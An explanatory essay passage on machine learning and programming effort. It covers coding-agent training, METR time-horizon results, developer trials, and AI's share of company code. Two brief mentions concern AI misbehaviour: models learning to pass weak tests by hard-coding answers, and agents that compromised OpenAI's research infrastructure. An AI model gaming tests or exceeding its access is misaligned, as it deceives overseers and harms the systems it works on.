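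The comparison still has some value. Google's engineers wrote TensorFlow for many purposes, so only part of that work should count towards Translate, just as a FORTRAN programmer did not have to write the compiler. The 500 lines did work that had previously needed a very large, specialised program. But they are a poor measure of effort, because a short model can take years of research to find.

In an internal remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the Google engineer Eric Lehman wrote that deep learning had "reset the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. Google did well afterwards, but a small startup still beat its new translator on benchmarks. This suggests that much of the specialised programming Google had accumulated over a decade was no longer necessary for good translation. The remark is one person's impression, though Lehman worked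 at the company that had the most to lose.

Translation has since moved towards general-purpose models. In December 2025 Google began using its language model Gemini for text translation in Translate, starting with English and nearly 20 other languages. Google said this improved the handling of idioms and slang. Gemini also answers questions and writes code, so its developers can spread the cost of training it over many tasks. It is closer to the general-purpose learning machine that Samuel considered a distant prospect than to the single-purpose network of 2016.

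### The code around the model

Counting only the lines in a model can leave out most of a system's code. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that only a tiny fraction of the code in many machine-learning systems does any learning or prediction. The rest collects and checks data, converts it into a suitable form, manages computers, delivers results and watches for faults. They suggested that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects a ready-made learning package to everything else.

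The 5% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. It supports the argument that writing a learning component from scratch can take less work than connecting a general one. Still, the proportion would not have surprised Samuel, because learning by generalization took up just under 10% of his checkers program.

Their stronger point is about people's time. They found that machine-learning systems are relatively fast and cheap to develop but difficult and expensive to maintain. Ordinary programs have well-defined parts that a programmer can change separately. In a learned system, changing one input can alter the weight of all the others. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

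In one of their examples, a company changes its product numbers but gives its model both the old and the new ones to ease the change. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions fail even though nobody has touched the model. To prevent this, people have to track which data each model uses, and ordinary programming tools did not do that for them. The settings also need care, and in a mature system they can take up more lines than the conventional code.

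This weakens any claim that learning saves effort in proportion to the rules it replaces. It does not show that learning saves nothing, because Sculley and colleagues did not compare these systems with hand-written ones that do the same job. Often no such comparison was possible because, as they point out, people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour effectively in program logic alone. Chinook and the old Stockfish are unusual in that a good hand-written version existed. In many other cases, the alternative to a learned program with a lot of glue code would have been a much worse program, or none.

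The code that defines the model is still a small part of a machine learning system, though shared software has made the rest easier to build. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a complete system for training a chatbot and talking to it through a web page. It has about 8,000 lines of code, of which a few hundred define the neural network. Most of the others prepare text, run the training, test the model and serve its replies. Karpathy wrote it to be short and easy to read, and a commercial service needs far more code for security, monitoring and large numbers of users. But one person could write all the code specific to a working chatbot by using other people's libraries for the rest.

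## Language models that write programs

In Stockfish and Google Translate, a trained network took over work that written code had done. Language models instead save people work by writing the code for them. If someone asks for a web page that converts currencies, for example, the model produces ordinary code that a programmer can read, run and change. The learning took place when developers trained the model, so the finished program doesn't need to learn anything.

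### How a model learns to program

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, including public code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of this text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

error = −log p

where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 1.61 if p was 0.2 and only 0.69 if p was 0.5. Nobody writes down the rules of a programming language for the network. It picks them up because they help to predict code.

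A network trained only in this way continues text, which is not the same as doing what somebody asks. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good replies and on people's judgments of which of two replies is better.

Next comes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model writes several solutions to a programming problem, and a separate program runs tests on each. One common scheme compares every attempt with the average:

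advantage = reward − average reward for the same problem

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely.

This follows Samuel's 1962 recipe, in which people supply a test and a mechanism for adjusting the weights. It also has weaknesses he knew about. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones, so training can separate good steps from bad only by averaging over a great many attempts. The model also learns whatever the tests reward, so if they are weak, it can learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. People therefore still have to write good tests, even though they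 don't have to write the solutions.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

A coding agent runs the trained model in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model the user's request and a list of permitted actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The model replies with an action. The program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. If a test fails, that text includes the error message, and the model can attempt a correction.

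Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example in *When AI builds itself*. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of computing jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

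### Learning and conversation in one system

In 1983, Samuel still considered learning and conversation unsolved problems, and he suspected that conversation depended on learning. Coding agents address both problems and support his suspicion. A model learns English and programming languages through the same training on text, and nobody had to build a separate system for conversation. Users can say what they want, answer the agent's questions about anything unclear and review its plan before it starts, much as Samuel had imagined.

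FORTRAN's users had to specify the method for solving a problem. People who give Claude an engineering problem supply the goal, but "they no longer need to supply the method", according to Anthropic. Specifying the method was the work Samuel hoped to reduce, and here the saving comes from machine learning rather than a better compiler. An agent is less dependable than a compiler in one respect. A FORTRAN statement has a fixed meaning, but a request in English may have several, and the agent can choose the wrong one.

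### Written code and learned weights

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is small enough to compare directly with Samuel's checkers program. Its basic model from October 2025 has 20 layers and represents each token by 1,280 numbers. Each layer has 12 × 1,280² weights, or about 19.66 million. Two tables, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them, each have a row of 1,280 weights for every one of 65,536 tokens, or about 83.89 million. The total is

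20 × 19.66 million + 2 × 83.89 million ≈ 561 million

| | Samuel's program, 1959 | nanochat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 6,800 instructions | about 8,000 lines |
| Learned weights | 16 active at a time | about 561 million |
| Weights per instruction or line | 0.0024 | about 70,000 |

The two programs are similar in length, but nanochat has about 35 million times as many weights. That ratio does not measure effort, because a line of Python does far more than an instruction for the IBM 704, and nanochat relies on PyTorch, a machine learning library much longer than nanochat itself. Other people had already collected and filtered the training text. Karpathy also needed about four hours on eight powerful processors, which cost roughly $100 to rent. The resulting chatbot is weak and far from being a useful coding agent.

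### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase for production use in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company first released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gave the 90% figure in its October report on the company's stock-market filing.

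Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Google's developers review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, and the percentage does not measure that work.

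These companies develop AI, and others may use it less. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), no one has measured the share across the whole industry.

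A high percentage doesn't mean that people write correspondingly less. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the rest would amount to

0.2 × 8 = 1.6

times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People were probably not typing that much, because the remainder includes code from other automatic tools and some of Claude's code that Anthropic failed to attribute. But Claude's share could have reached 80% through additional code alone, without anybody writing less.

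Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

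METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can't check this properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, the estimates fall from a factor of eight for lines of code to four for people's output and two for research progress, as one would expect if writing code is only part of the job.

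OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading this as a 3.1-fold gain in productivity, because several agents can run at once and some of their work may be useless.

### How long a task a model can finish

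METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the human working time of tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits what METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as a logistic curve. Such a curve can take the form

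chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and b fixes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of 27 hours and, for simplicity, b = 1. The chance of success is then 50% on a 27-hour task, 80% on one of 6 hours 45 minutes and 90% on one of three hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person that long, though an agent may finish much sooner. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and the researchers estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models matched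 or beat the skilled people it tested.

The models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Everyday work is also messier than a benchmark. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on that work. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that estimates of the 80% horizon based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally. The exact ratio is doubtful, because he extrapolated the benchmark figures from another index and some of the real tasks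 may have been impossible. But the gap is large enough that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a programmer can hand over 27 hours of ordinary work unsupervised.

### Trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saved programmers time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed AI tools for some tasks and forbade them for the others. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

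In a trial with only a few developers, who knew their own projects extremely well, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial is weak evidence about newcomers or unfamiliar code. Its more lasting result is that programmers can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that rely on their estimates.

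METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include no effect.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early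 2026, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. The agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the tools in either trial, so the 2025 slowdown is not a reliable guide to programming now.

### The work that remains

Faster coding helps only with the part of a job that consists of coding. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

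1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the project would speed up by a factor of only about 1.67.

Code review is one part of software development that has not kept up with faster coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Anthropic also found that human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

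Code review can also be partly automated. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People or other tools would still have had to find the rest.

Security adds further work. In its first weeks, Anthropic's security project Glasswing used a Claude model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the difficulty shifted from finding flaws to fixing them quickly enough. The agents are also a risk. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and its teams had to rebuild their workflows under stricter controls.

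Agents can also do maintenance. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it did not save anyone four years.

People also still decide what to build. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced for OpenAI's researchers, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

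In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI's output. METR's developers badly misjudged their own speed, so the drop may partly reflect more realistic estimates.

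### Cheaper programming and the number of programmers

Total programming effort can rise even when each program takes less effort, because people order programs that used to be too expensive. If each program takes a quarter of the effort it once did, total effort falls by 25% if people want three times as many programs and rises by 25% if they want five times as many.

The amount of code is rising fast. Programmers and agents made about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, on the code-hosting service GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. The number of commits doesn't measure whether the code is useful. Some of the growth comes from people who are not programmers. OpenAI found that over a quarter of the work that employees in business roles did with its coding agent, Codex, was engineering or coding.

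Part of the cost of programming has moved from labour to computing. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices, and researchers in the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Samuel hoped to save money as well as time, so these costs count against any saving in labour.

Official US statistics separate people who mainly write code from those who also design software. For 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 121,000 computer programmers and 1.9 million software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers. It projected that by 2034 the number of programmers would fall by 6% and the number of people in the other group would grow by 15%. There were more than 500,000 programmers in 2000, so most of the decline came before language models could write useful code, and some of it came from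 changes in job titles. The projections, which predate the agents of 2026, are evidence that demand for software work can grow while jobs confined to coding disappear, but they cannot show how many people software companies will need once agents do most of the coding.
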